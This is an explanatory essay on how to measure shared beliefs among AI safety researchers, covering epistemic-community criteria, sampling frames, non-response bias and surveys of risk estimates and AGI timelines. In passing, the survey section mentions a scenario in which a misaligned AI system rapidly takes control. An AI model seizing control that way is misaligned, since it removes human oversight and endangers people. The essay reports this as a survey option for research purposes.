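# Measuring whether AI safety researchers share beliefs: surveys, networks and text analysis

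## What a shared belief is and what can be observed of it

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term broadly, to cover technical controls on AI systems and the organisational procedures and governance standards around them. Alignment, one technical problem within AI safety, is the problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values, even in situations unlike those it encountered in training. Much of the field's concern is with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. An AI safety researcher is, roughly, someone who works on preventing serious harm from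 advanced AI, though studies define the group differently.

Some AI safety researchers advise governments, some work at the companies that build the most capable systems, and some sign public letters about what should happen next. People who argue about their influence often assume that these researchers think alike, or that they don't. Do these researchers share beliefs, and how could anyone tell?

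In the simplest sense, members of a group share a belief when they would give similar answers to the same question. This kind of agreement doesn't depend on how certain they are. Two researchers who each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent agree, even though neither claims to know what will happen. If one put it at 2 per cent and the other at 95 per cent, both would be fairly sure of the outcome but would disagree strongly.

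Getting researchers to answer the same question takes some work, because the field's vocabulary is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues warn in a note to their glossary that other authors use non-equivalent definitions. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two groups of writers with opposed forecasts had to agree on a meaning for "strong AGI" (they chose "humans in the cloud") before they could compare their views. When an interviewer gave 17 AI safety experts a definition of human-level AI for *Big Picture AI Safety*, they often objected to it and answered a question they liked better. So if one researcher forecasts human-level AI in 2030 and another in 2045, they may disagree about the pace of progress, or they may mean different things by the term.

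### Haas's four criteria

The standard account of shared belief among experts comes from political science. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, wanted to explain how governments come to coordinate policy on problems they understand poorly, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. Part of the explanation, Haas argued, lies with epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need. Its members have four things in common:

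- normative beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes;
- standards of validity, meaning their own criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge;
- a policy aim, or in Haas's phrase a "common policy enterprise": a set of practices directed at the problem, presumably out of a conviction that human welfare will gain.

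In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) judged that the idea had not evolved much beyond that 1992 volume, so it still makes sense to work from Haas's wording. Each of his criteria can be restated as a claim about AI that researchers can accept or reject.

A usable proposition already exists for normative beliefs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". However, this wording mixes values with facts. Someone who rejects the statement might be indifferent to catastrophe, but more probably thinks no catastrophe is coming. A question that stipulated the facts would test values more directly, for example: "If delaying advanced AI by ten years cut the risk of human extinction by one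 percentage point, would the delay be worth it?"

One example of a causal proposition is that an advanced AI system will tend to protect its own existence, whatever its final goal. This is a form of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Only 21 per cent of Field's respondents had heard of the term. People who have never heard of an idea have not rejected it, so a questionnaire that offers them only "agree" and "disagree" will record opinions they do not have.

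Researchers could describe their standards of validity by saying whether a developer's finding that its own model is safe should count as established before an independent team has checked it. Navaie thinks it should not, because to claim that a system is safe is to claim that something will never happen, which takes much stronger evidence than a claim that the system can do something. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. This is very weak evidence, because there was only one coder and, with ten papers, the true share could be as high as 28 per cent. Even a large sample would only show what researchers do, and a researcher can consider independent checking essential but publish without it because nobody was available to do it.

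The policy aim calls for a proposition about what governments or companies should do, such as "The US government should have the means to slow frontier AI development if that becomes necessary." *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to roughly that effect. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026) described the same letter as urging the government to slow development. These demands are different, since many people could want the government to be able to slow development without wanting it to do so this year. A loosely worded survey item would count them together with people who want development slowed now.

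Researchers can also share an agenda without sharing a policy aim in this narrower sense. The Singapore document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and Bengio and colleagues present it as a consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document". Wanting more research on monitoring AI agents does not commit a contributor to a position on whether to slow their development.

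Haas uses the criteria together because any one of them alone would count too many groups as epistemic communities. Members of a profession may share causal beliefs but not values, while interest groups have shared values without a common causal account. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, but the Keynesians among them might be an epistemic community.

A survey therefore has to ask the same people about all four propositions. If separate polls find that 80 per cent of a group accept each one, the share who accept all four could be anything from 20 per cent, if a different fifth of the group dissents each time, to 80 per cent, if the same fifth always does. In general, when shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ accept the four propositions, the share who accept all of them is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ − 3 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smallest of the four shares.

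Surveys also have to include people outside AI safety. Field's 78 per cent came from AI experts of various kinds, so a similar figure among AI safety researchers would do little to distinguish them from others in AI.

It is less clear how much members can disagree. Haas expects them to have intense debates, and the definition gives no figure for how many must agree. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, a study of nuclear arms control, suggested that the American epistemic community in that field was several factions with common ground against shared rivals. If that is enough, AI safety researchers could split over whether to halt AI development and still form one community, provided they agreed on something more general. On a stricter reading, the split might disqualify them. A study's result can therefore depend heavily on how general its questions are.

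### Belief, public statement, attention and association

Nobody can observe a belief directly. Outsiders can observe what researchers say in public, what they pay attention to and whom they work with, but can easily mistake any of these for what the researchers believe.

Two researchers can work closely on the same problem and still hold opposite beliefs about policy. Suppose they write a paper together on detecting deception in language models. One thinks governments should immediately pause the training of more capable systems, and the other thinks a pause would do harm. Neither has said so publicly, perhaps because the first works for an AI company and the second dislikes arguing online. An analyst who had only the paper would probably put them in the same camp.

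The pause is a realistic topic for such a pair. Some experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* listed advocating a pause among the AI safety movement's mistakes. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) describes how her views on stopping AI differ from those of the people she meets through her work on the subject. For example, she thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive restriction, and that a halt would be unlikely to last an extremely long time.

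Real co-authors can disagree about even larger matters. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will arrive gradually. All four helped write the Asterisk essay, which lists eleven points of agreement, including that alignment is unsolved, but says its co-authors "wildly" disagree about the long-term future. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the *AI 2027* side's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". In a graph of who has written with whom, the essay would link all four in the same way as people who agree about everything.

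Narayanan and Kapoor are also among the more than ninety authors listed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), along with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction risk. Appearing together on that list is weak evidence of a shared outlook.

People can also stop working together and still share a belief. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", two current employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Sorting people by employer would now separate Coxon from the two employees who agreed with him.

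Public statements are a better guide to belief than employment is, but people make them to achieve something. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them in conversation. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned of. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". But they agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and they had used the letter to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Only about a quarter of those contacted took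 part, and many were not AI safety researchers, so the proportions may not apply to anyone else. But Vardi's case alone shows that signing a letter does not reliably indicate agreement with its text.

Researchers' attention to a topic is even weaker evidence of what they believe. Seven of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models. Two of the seven added that the field should focus on that possibility however likely it is, because researchers can study today's models but not a design that doesn't exist yet. Someone who reasons this way would work on language models even if they expected something else to come first, so a count of research topics doesn't show how many researchers hold each forecast.

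There is still reason to expect people who associate with each other to share beliefs. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community tend to join groups that reflect or promote their principles. But in the same article he wrote that ties between members strengthen their commitments and make them less likely to recant beliefs that their fellows share. If that is right, a close network might continue to show agreement for some time after individuals had begun to have doubts.

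### What each kind of evidence records

The main kinds of evidence differ in which of these things they capture, and therefore in which of Haas's criteria they can help with.

| Evidence | What it records | Haas's criteria it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | Stated belief | Any of the four, if the questions cover them |
| Co-authorship and citation networks | Association | None directly; they describe the network whose members might share beliefs |
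| Forum texts | Attention and argument | Mainly causal beliefs and standards of validity |
| Policy submissions | Public position | Mainly the policy aim, sometimes with the causal beliefs behind it |

A stated belief is what someone says they believe, and that can depend on who will read it. Anonymous respondents have little reason to tailor their answers to an audience, whereas Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees read and approved the account of their views before it appeared. An interviewee's silence on a topic is also hard to interpret. When *Big Picture AI Safety* attributes a view to seven respondents, the other ten did not necessarily reject it, because not every topic came up in every conversation.

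Forum texts have the advantage that people give reasons in them. This matters because two people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons do not share the causal beliefs that Haas had in mind. But forum texts only cover people who choose to write.

It can also be unclear whose position a policy submission expresses. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that OpenAI published a long text in September 2026 in favour of mandatory national safety requirements. The text establishes the company's position but not how many of its researchers share it.

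Haas advised analysts to reconstruct members' beliefs from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographical accounts and interviews, and then to map the causal claims and the network. He thought this was easier in disciplines that rely heavily on equations, where an analyst can check whether two people's models contain the same variables. Disputes about how AI might escape human control seldom take that form, and *Big Picture AI Safety* began from the observation that many of the relevant opinions exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". An analyst won't find those opinions in documents but could ask people about them directly, after deciding whom to ask. There is no agreed list of AI safety researchers.

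## Who is counted, and who answers

Nobody needs a licence to work on AI safety, so surveys of the field can't start from a register, as surveys of doctors can. People who study the field have to build their own list of researchers, and their results depend heavily on how they build it.

The target population is everyone a study is meant to describe, in this case everyone who works on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The sampling frame is the list of people, papers or posts from which the study draws its sample. Coverage error occurs when the frame omits people in the target population or includes people outside it. Non-response occurs when people on the list receive the questionnaire but don't answer it.

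### Sampling frames

Seven kinds of frame are in use or within easy reach.

| Sampling frame | Who is on it | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | People with accepted papers at large AI conferences | Company staff who don't publish; policy researchers; people who write mainly preprints or forum posts |
| Staff lists | Employees of organisations known for AI safety | Academics who do the same work without the label; many Chinese groups; anyone who has resigned |
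| Event attendees | People whom the organisers invited and who came | People outside the organisers' circles, including many critics |
| Forum users | People who post or comment on sites such as LessWrong | Researchers who never post, or who write in other languages |
| Fellowship alumni | Graduates of AI safety training programmes | Senior researchers who entered before the programmes existed |
| Reading lists | Authors of works that the compilers consider central | Newcomers and dissenters |
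| Self-identification | Anyone who says they work on AI safety | People who do such work under another name, or never hear of the study |

Conference papers are the easiest of these to collect. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Of the 2,182 papers that qualified, only 28 dealt primarily with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or AI control (ways of keeping a system safe even if it works against its overseers). Silva takes this to mean that the field's peer-reviewed research rarely addresses the catastrophes used to justify the field in public. But the corpus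 excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and specialists in these topics may publish there instead. Either way, a survey of conference authors would reach few of these specialists.

Researchers who start from the same papers can still end up with different sampling frames. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered conference papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Silva later found 1,882 of their safety papers in the new corpus and classed only 27.3 per cent of them as safety research. Most of the rest were classed as general machine learning or as work on the reliability of ordinary systems. Agreement on ethics papers was much higher, at 81.1 per cent. The studies differ on safety because Roytburg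 and Miller used a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability, so neither is mistaken. But a pollster who contacted everyone who had written a "safety paper" would reach a very different group depending on which study's labels they used.

Some sampling frames include AI ethics scholars, who mostly study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and others leave them out. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) treated safety and ethics as one field and accepted anyone who said they did relevant research. However, only people who heard about the study could take part. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and also used social media and Google Scholar searches. Of their 93 respondents, 91 per cent were in North America or Europe and 71 per cent worked in academia.

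Researchers who publish only in Chinese are missing from most sampling frames. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an overview from a project that tracks emerging technology, covers only articles with an English title or abstract. In its data, 12 per cent of AI safety articles have at least one Chinese author, compared with 40 per cent that have at least one American author. The true Chinese share could be much higher, but it can't be determined from this source.

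Event organisers and compilers of reading lists choose people or works partly for their standing among colleagues. When attendees at a summit on existential risk were surveyed in February 2026, critics complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook. *What holds AI safety together?* uses 200 hand-picked papers, and one reader objected that the MATS fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers.

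Staff lists omit people who have left. Jacob Coxon would have dropped off Anthropic's list when he resigned in alarm, and so would a colleague who left because they had come to think the danger was exaggerated. The first departure would lower the average level of concern among the remaining staff and the second would raise it, so it isn't obvious whether the lists lead to overestimates or underestimates of concern overall.

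### The size of the field

Estimates of the field's size vary, as do the definitions they use. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent of all papers accepted by the ten conferences that year. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about neglected AI risks, uses a keyword search and reports over 2,000 papers for 2025, about 12 per cent of a pool of similar size. ETO counts about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, but it includes work on gender bias and algorithmic fairness and is not limited to a few conferences.

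None of these figures directly gives the number of AI safety researchers. The 200 hand-picked papers have 1,815 authors, some of whom may have run one experiment and gone back to other work. Roytburg and Miller's 20,690 authors include AI ethics researchers as well as safety researchers.

The most detailed recent headcount, from September 2025, comes to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people who each work half-time count as one). The compiler listed about 115 organisations and used their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications to make an educated guess at how many people in each worked on safety. About 600 did technical work. The other 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy, so not all of them were researchers.

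Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. The compiler had listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone from the center put its technical staff at 18. Another organisation appeared twice. The count included 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged in it. Commenters on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* had already struggled to count that centre's researchers in 2022. One started with 21 research fellows and settled on 5 as a conservative figure, while another started with the 5 people on the relevant web page and had doubts about two of them.

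These numbers are small, and the bigger omission is probably people who do safety work at places not known for it. The count included only 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

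The field is also growing so fast that any headcount is soon out of date. Training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If half of them stayed in AI safety, they would roughly equal the whole 2025 headcount. A survey with 100 respondents would have reached at most about 9 per cent of the field based on that headcount, and half of one per cent based on Roytburg and Miller's author list.

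### People who don't answer

Suppose that someone has settled on a frame and sent out a questionnaire. The true average for everyone on the list is a mixture of the people who answered and the people who didn't, in proportion to their numbers. If we subtract this true average from the average among respondents, we get the non-response bias:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

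In an invented example, a survey asks 200 AI safety researchers for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Sixty people answer, and their mean is 34 per cent. The other 140 would have averaged 15 per cent, but nobody knows this. The true mean for all 200 is (60 × 34 + 140 × 15) / 200 = 20.7 per cent. The bias is the share who didn't answer times the difference between the two groups' means, or 0.7 × (34 − 15) = 13.3 percentage points.

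A low response rate does not by itself bias the result. If the 140 who didn't answer would also have averaged 34 per cent, the bias would be zero. A high response rate reduces the bias even when the two groups differ. With 90 per cent answering and the same 19-point gap, the bias falls to 1.9 points. We can see the response rate from the survey, but not the gap. Without any assumption about those 140, their mean could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so the true mean could be anywhere from 10.2 to 80.2 per cent.

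People who answer these surveys probably differ from those who don't. People who worry a lot about catastrophe may be more eager to fill in a questionnaire about it. Company employees may fear breaching confidentiality, and some researchers ignore requests for numerical estimates of this kind because they think the estimates are meaningless. When a study recruits openly on social media, nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate is unknown.

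Sending out more questionnaires doesn't help if the same kinds of people answer. Suppose the invented survey goes to 2,000 people instead of 200, and 600 answer, again with a mean of 34 per cent. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 24 points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval narrows from about 28–40 per cent to about 32–36 per cent, but the true mean is still 20.7 per cent. The larger survey is just as wrong but looks much more precise, because the confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error.

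Non-response can also make a group look more united than it is. In an extreme version of the example, all 60 respondents say 34 per cent and the other 140 would all have said 15 per cent. The survey would show perfect agreement, but the standard deviation across all 200 would be 8.7 points.

Coverage error follows the same arithmetic. If the sampling frame omits part of the target population, the bias equals the omitted share times the gap between the people on the list and the people missing from it. A survey answered by everyone on a summit's guest list has no non-response error for the guests, but it provides no data on anyone else.

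### When concern is the entry requirement

Even if a survey reached every AI safety researcher and all of them answered, part of any agreement it found about the danger of advanced AI would come from who enters and stays in the field. Many people go into AI safety because they think advanced AI could do enormous harm, and those who stop thinking so have less reason to stay.

Suppose AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were spread evenly from 0 to 40 per cent, and everyone above 20 per cent, and no one else, went into safety work. Safety researchers' estimates would then run from 20 to 40 per cent, half the original range, even though nobody had persuaded anyone.

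Some descriptions of the field assume that its members share beliefs. Silva cites earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues that treats AI safety as an epistemic community whose members have, among other things, "shared commitments to long-term and catastrophic risk". This description may well be accurate, but anyone who uses it to decide who is a member can't then report the shared commitments as a finding.

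This circularity makes the agreement weaker evidence that the researchers' warnings are correct, because people who considered the same arguments and found them unconvincing are mostly not in the sample. The agreement is still real, so a minister who consults AI safety researchers will hear similar warnings from them.

It also leaves many other questions open. People who all worry about catastrophe can still disagree about what to do, as the disputes over a pause show, and about what would count as evidence that a system is safe. If AI safety researchers did agree on such matters, a requirement that people be worried before they enter the field would not be enough to explain the agreement.

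This reply is much less convincing for questions closely tied to the entry requirement. Someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to spend a career on its dangers now, so the requirement also produces some agreement on shorter timelines. A useful check would compare AI safety researchers with outsiders equally worried about catastrophe. If the researchers still agreed with one another more than the outsiders did, their level of concern couldn't be the reason.

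Silva faced a similar problem and handled it in a similar way. The study's definitions put most research on social bias in the ethics category, so a finding that safety papers neglect race would have followed partly from the definitions. Silva therefore added measures that didn't depend on the category, such as whether an abstract described racial harm in safety or ethics vocabulary. Only 3 of 254 papers on race used safety vocabulary, alone or with ethics vocabulary.

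### Stratifying, weighting and following up

Researchers can reduce these errors, though every method needs an assumption of its own. They can, for example, stratify the sample by dividing the frame into subgroups such as company staff, academics and civil servants, sampling from each, and reporting their answers separately. This prevents a large subgroup's answers from obscuring those of a small one, but it requires a frame that covers every subgroup and enough answers from each. Bo and colleagues had 32 technical respondents but only 10 who worked mainly on normative questions, so one changed answer would move the normative group's result by ten percentage points.

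Weighting adjusts the results after the responses are in. Suppose the 200 people in the invented survey were 100 academics and 100 company employees, and the 60 who answered were 45 academics with a mean of 38 per cent and 15 company employees with a mean of 22 per cent. Giving each group half the weight, to match its share of the 200, lowers the estimate from 34 to 30 per cent, which is closer to the true figure of 20.7 per cent but still too high. Weighting would have removed all the bias only if the people who answered in each group resembled those who didn't. It also requires knowing the real proportions of the groups. For AI safety, those would have to come from a headcount, which may contain errors like the organisation listed twice.

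Following up non-respondents addresses the gap more directly. The surveyors could pick 28 of the 140 non-respondents at random and try them again with phone calls, a shorter questionnaire or a request from a colleague. If all 28 answered and averaged 15 per cent, adding 0.3 × 34 and 0.7 × 15 would give the right answer. These 28 answers would be more useful than another 540 from volunteers. Some of the 28 will refuse again, and the formula then applies to them, though the remaining bias is usually smaller.

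### Respondent-driven sampling

None of these methods can find people who were never on the list. In respondent-driven sampling, members of the population recruit each other. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed it in 1997 for groups that have no list of members. According to Columbia Public Health's *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, researchers have used it with drug users, street children and jazz musicians.

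Respondent-driven sampling begins with a few respondents, called seeds, whom the researchers choose. According to *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, each respondent gets a limited number of coupons to pass on to others, which lets the researchers trace who recruited whom. The limit stops a few sociable people from filling the sample with their friends. Over several waves, recruitment can reach people who are only distantly connected to the seeds.

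People with many contacts are still more likely to receive a coupon, so analysts commonly weight each respondent by one divided by the number of people they know in the population. Suppose half the respondents each know 40 AI safety researchers and put the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent, while the other half each know 10 and put it at 10 per cent. The simple average is 20 per cent. With weights of 1/40 and 1/10, the average is 14 per cent.

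Jazz musicians are a useful comparison because there is no complete list of them either. Jeffri (2003), in *Changing the Beat*, surveyed a random sample from the musicians' union and a separate sample recruited by referral. The union musicians were 52 years old on average and the referred musicians 43. In New York, 17.3 per cent of the union sample was black, against 32.8 per cent of the referral sample. Across the cities, 85 per cent of the union musicians worked full-time in music, compared with 55.3 per cent of the referred musicians. Yet almost the same share of each sample, about 45 per cent, had a university degree. A union list would have been adequate for studying education but quite misleading about income or race. Staff lists of AI safety organisations could easily have the same weakness, and researchers would need a second sample to find out which questions were affected.

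Referral also has problems. ICPSR's *Study of Jazz Artists 2001*, the archived data from the project, records 264 interviews in New York and 300 in San Francisco, but only 59 in Detroit, too few to use. The weighting also assumes that people choose recruits at random from among their contacts, report the number of contacts accurately, and belong to one connected network. AI safety researchers might pass coupons mainly to people they agree with, and a critic who has fallen out with everyone would get none. Each respondent also decides who counts as an AI safety researcher, so the problem of definition remains. Columbia Public Health notes that specialists still disagree about how well such estimates represent a whole population.

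### Capture–recapture

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many people are missing from both. Biologists use the idea to count fish. They catch some, tag them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have tags. If the first list has *n*₁ people, the second has *n*₂, and *m* people are on both, the size of the population is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a list of conference authors contains 400 AI safety researchers, a list compiled from staff pages contains 300, and 60 people appear on both. Those 60 are a fifth of the staff list. If the staff list is representative of the field, then about a fifth of the field are conference authors, and since there are 400 of them, the field has about 2,000 people. The two lists together contain 640 people, so about 1,360 would be on neither.

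Jeffri's team used this method to estimate that there were 33,003 jazz musicians in the New York area and 18,733 around San Francisco. Those totals seem high because the team defined the population with a broad question, "Do you ever play or sing jazz music?" A similarly broad question about AI safety would also produce a very large estimate of the field's size.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Well-known researchers are likely to be on both, which inflates *m* and makes the field look too small. With 120 shared names instead of 60, the estimate would drop to 1,000. Company staff who appear on a team page but are not allowed to publish have the opposite effect. If the analyst failed to match 10 of the 60 people because their names appeared in different forms, the estimate would rise to 2,400. The total would still leave out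 researchers who had no chance of appearing on either list, such as those who publish only in Chinese and work at institutes the compilers had never heard of.

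## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

Surveys of AI safety researchers are usually small and rarely use the same questions. But several include respondents' comments on how they understood the questions, which help show when different answers reflect different beliefs rather than different readings of a question.

### The chance of a catastrophe and how it would happen

In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included the research team at Bensinger's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy passed the questions to their colleagues.

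In both questions, respondents gave the probability that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the second, it was AI systems not doing what "the people deploying them wanted/intended". Someone who expects developers to ignore good safety research could reasonably give a higher answer to the second.

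Forty-four of about 117 people answered, or roughly 38 per cent. The median was 0.2 for the first question and 0.3 for the second, and the means were about 0.3 and 0.4. Individual answers varied widely, with one person giving 0.019 and 0.02 and another 0.98 and 0.96. Since 73 people didn't answer, the mean for all 117 on the first question could be from about 0.11 to 0.74. The 117 is approximate because OpenAI's contact posted the questions in an 85-person Slack channel and guessed how many of its members qualified. No respondent marked DeepMind as their affiliation, but 17 gave no affiliation, so some of its staff may have taken part.

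The comments show that answers depended heavily on how respondents interpreted the wording. One respondent answered 0.5 to the second question but thought 0.15 was closer on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 0.56 but would have given 0.38 if the wording was meant literally. A third couldn't tell whether "drastically less" covered a wonderful future that might have been better still, and chose a number between the answers for the two readings.

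People who give the same probability may also have different catastrophes in mind. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tried to find out which ones. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (56 per cent). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then divided 100 per cent among five scenarios and an "other" option. In one scenario, taken from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, AI capabilities grow very quickly and a misaligned system takes control.

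The median estimates were between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other", but few individuals thought the scenarios were about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less.

Clarke and colleagues also calculated that if respondents had been completely polarised, with six equal camps each certain of a different option, answers would have been about 28 percentage points from the mean on average. The actual figure was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario, so respondents disagreed considerably about how AI would cause a catastrophe but weren't fully polarised. They also weren't very confident in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

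Some of this disagreement may again come from wording. The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" included a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues meant to include such cases, but guessed that most respondents hadn't thought of them.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Bensinger had made a public prediction about the result before running the survey. In 2017, when he discussed the question with a researcher outside MIRI, he expected at least 80 per cent of AI safety researchers at five organisations to assign a probability above 10 per cent to a claim close to his first survey question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58 per cent) did so.

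The sample is small, and the result depends on the threshold. At least two of the other eight answered exactly 10 per cent, so if the prediction had been about "10 per cent or more", the figure would have been at least 68 per cent. Bensinger thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, studied such misjudgements more systematically. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom had seen a post on the forum LessWrong. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The response rate is unknown, and only about 40 per cent of the respondents had spent two years or more in the field. Google DeepMind is again missing from the employers that respondents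 chose to name.

Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They did this first for themselves ("I think X") and later for the alignment research community as a whole ("I think the community believes X"). Comparing the two sets of answers, Berg and colleagues found several mismatches:

- Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that the community did.
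- Most rejected the idea that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, but they predicted that the community would accept it.
- Respondents were more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought others were.
- They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how many colleagues would pick high intelligence as the quality that makes someone most effective.

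In the first three errors, as in Bensinger's, researchers thought their colleagues were more alarmed, or stricter about capabilities work, than the colleagues' own answers suggested. But they predicted very well which research directions the community would call promising, correctly putting evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at the top and theoretical work near the bottom. Perhaps this is because researchers can see what their colleagues work on but may never hear their private forecasts.

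The errors may be smaller than they look, for two reasons. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, but Berg and colleagues checked the predictions against the answers of 125 volunteers from one website, LessWrong. If researchers who don't read it expect AGI sooner, the predictions might have been right. The question format is also poorly suited to a divided group. Someone who thinks that 55 per cent of researchers expect AGI within five years might tick "somewhat agree" and then appear to have misjudged a community that is split almost evenly. Berg and colleagues suggested that a future tool could let people predict the full distribution of answers, which would solve the second problem.

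Even so, one researcher's account of what "the field" believes is poor evidence of what its members would say in private, particularly about timelines.

### The 2026 Summit survey

The best-known recent figures come from a survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, for their risk estimates, AGI timelines and funding priorities. The results cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to publication, which the organisers acknowledged added a bias beyond the choice of guests.

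| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The mean risk estimate was 34 per cent, well above the median, because nine people answered 70 per cent or more. The most common answers were between 20 and 29 per cent.

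The exact question, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?", doesn't mention AI. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, but one wrote that full extinction was fairly hard, and that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The answers therefore aren't strictly estimates of risk from AI, and comparing them with Bensinger's medians isn't a sound way to find a trend.

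Respondents had more trouble with the word "disempowerment". One didn't count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another took the word to mean that humanity had lost control and that few or none of its values survived, which excluded a deliberate handover to successors who shared many of those values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now.

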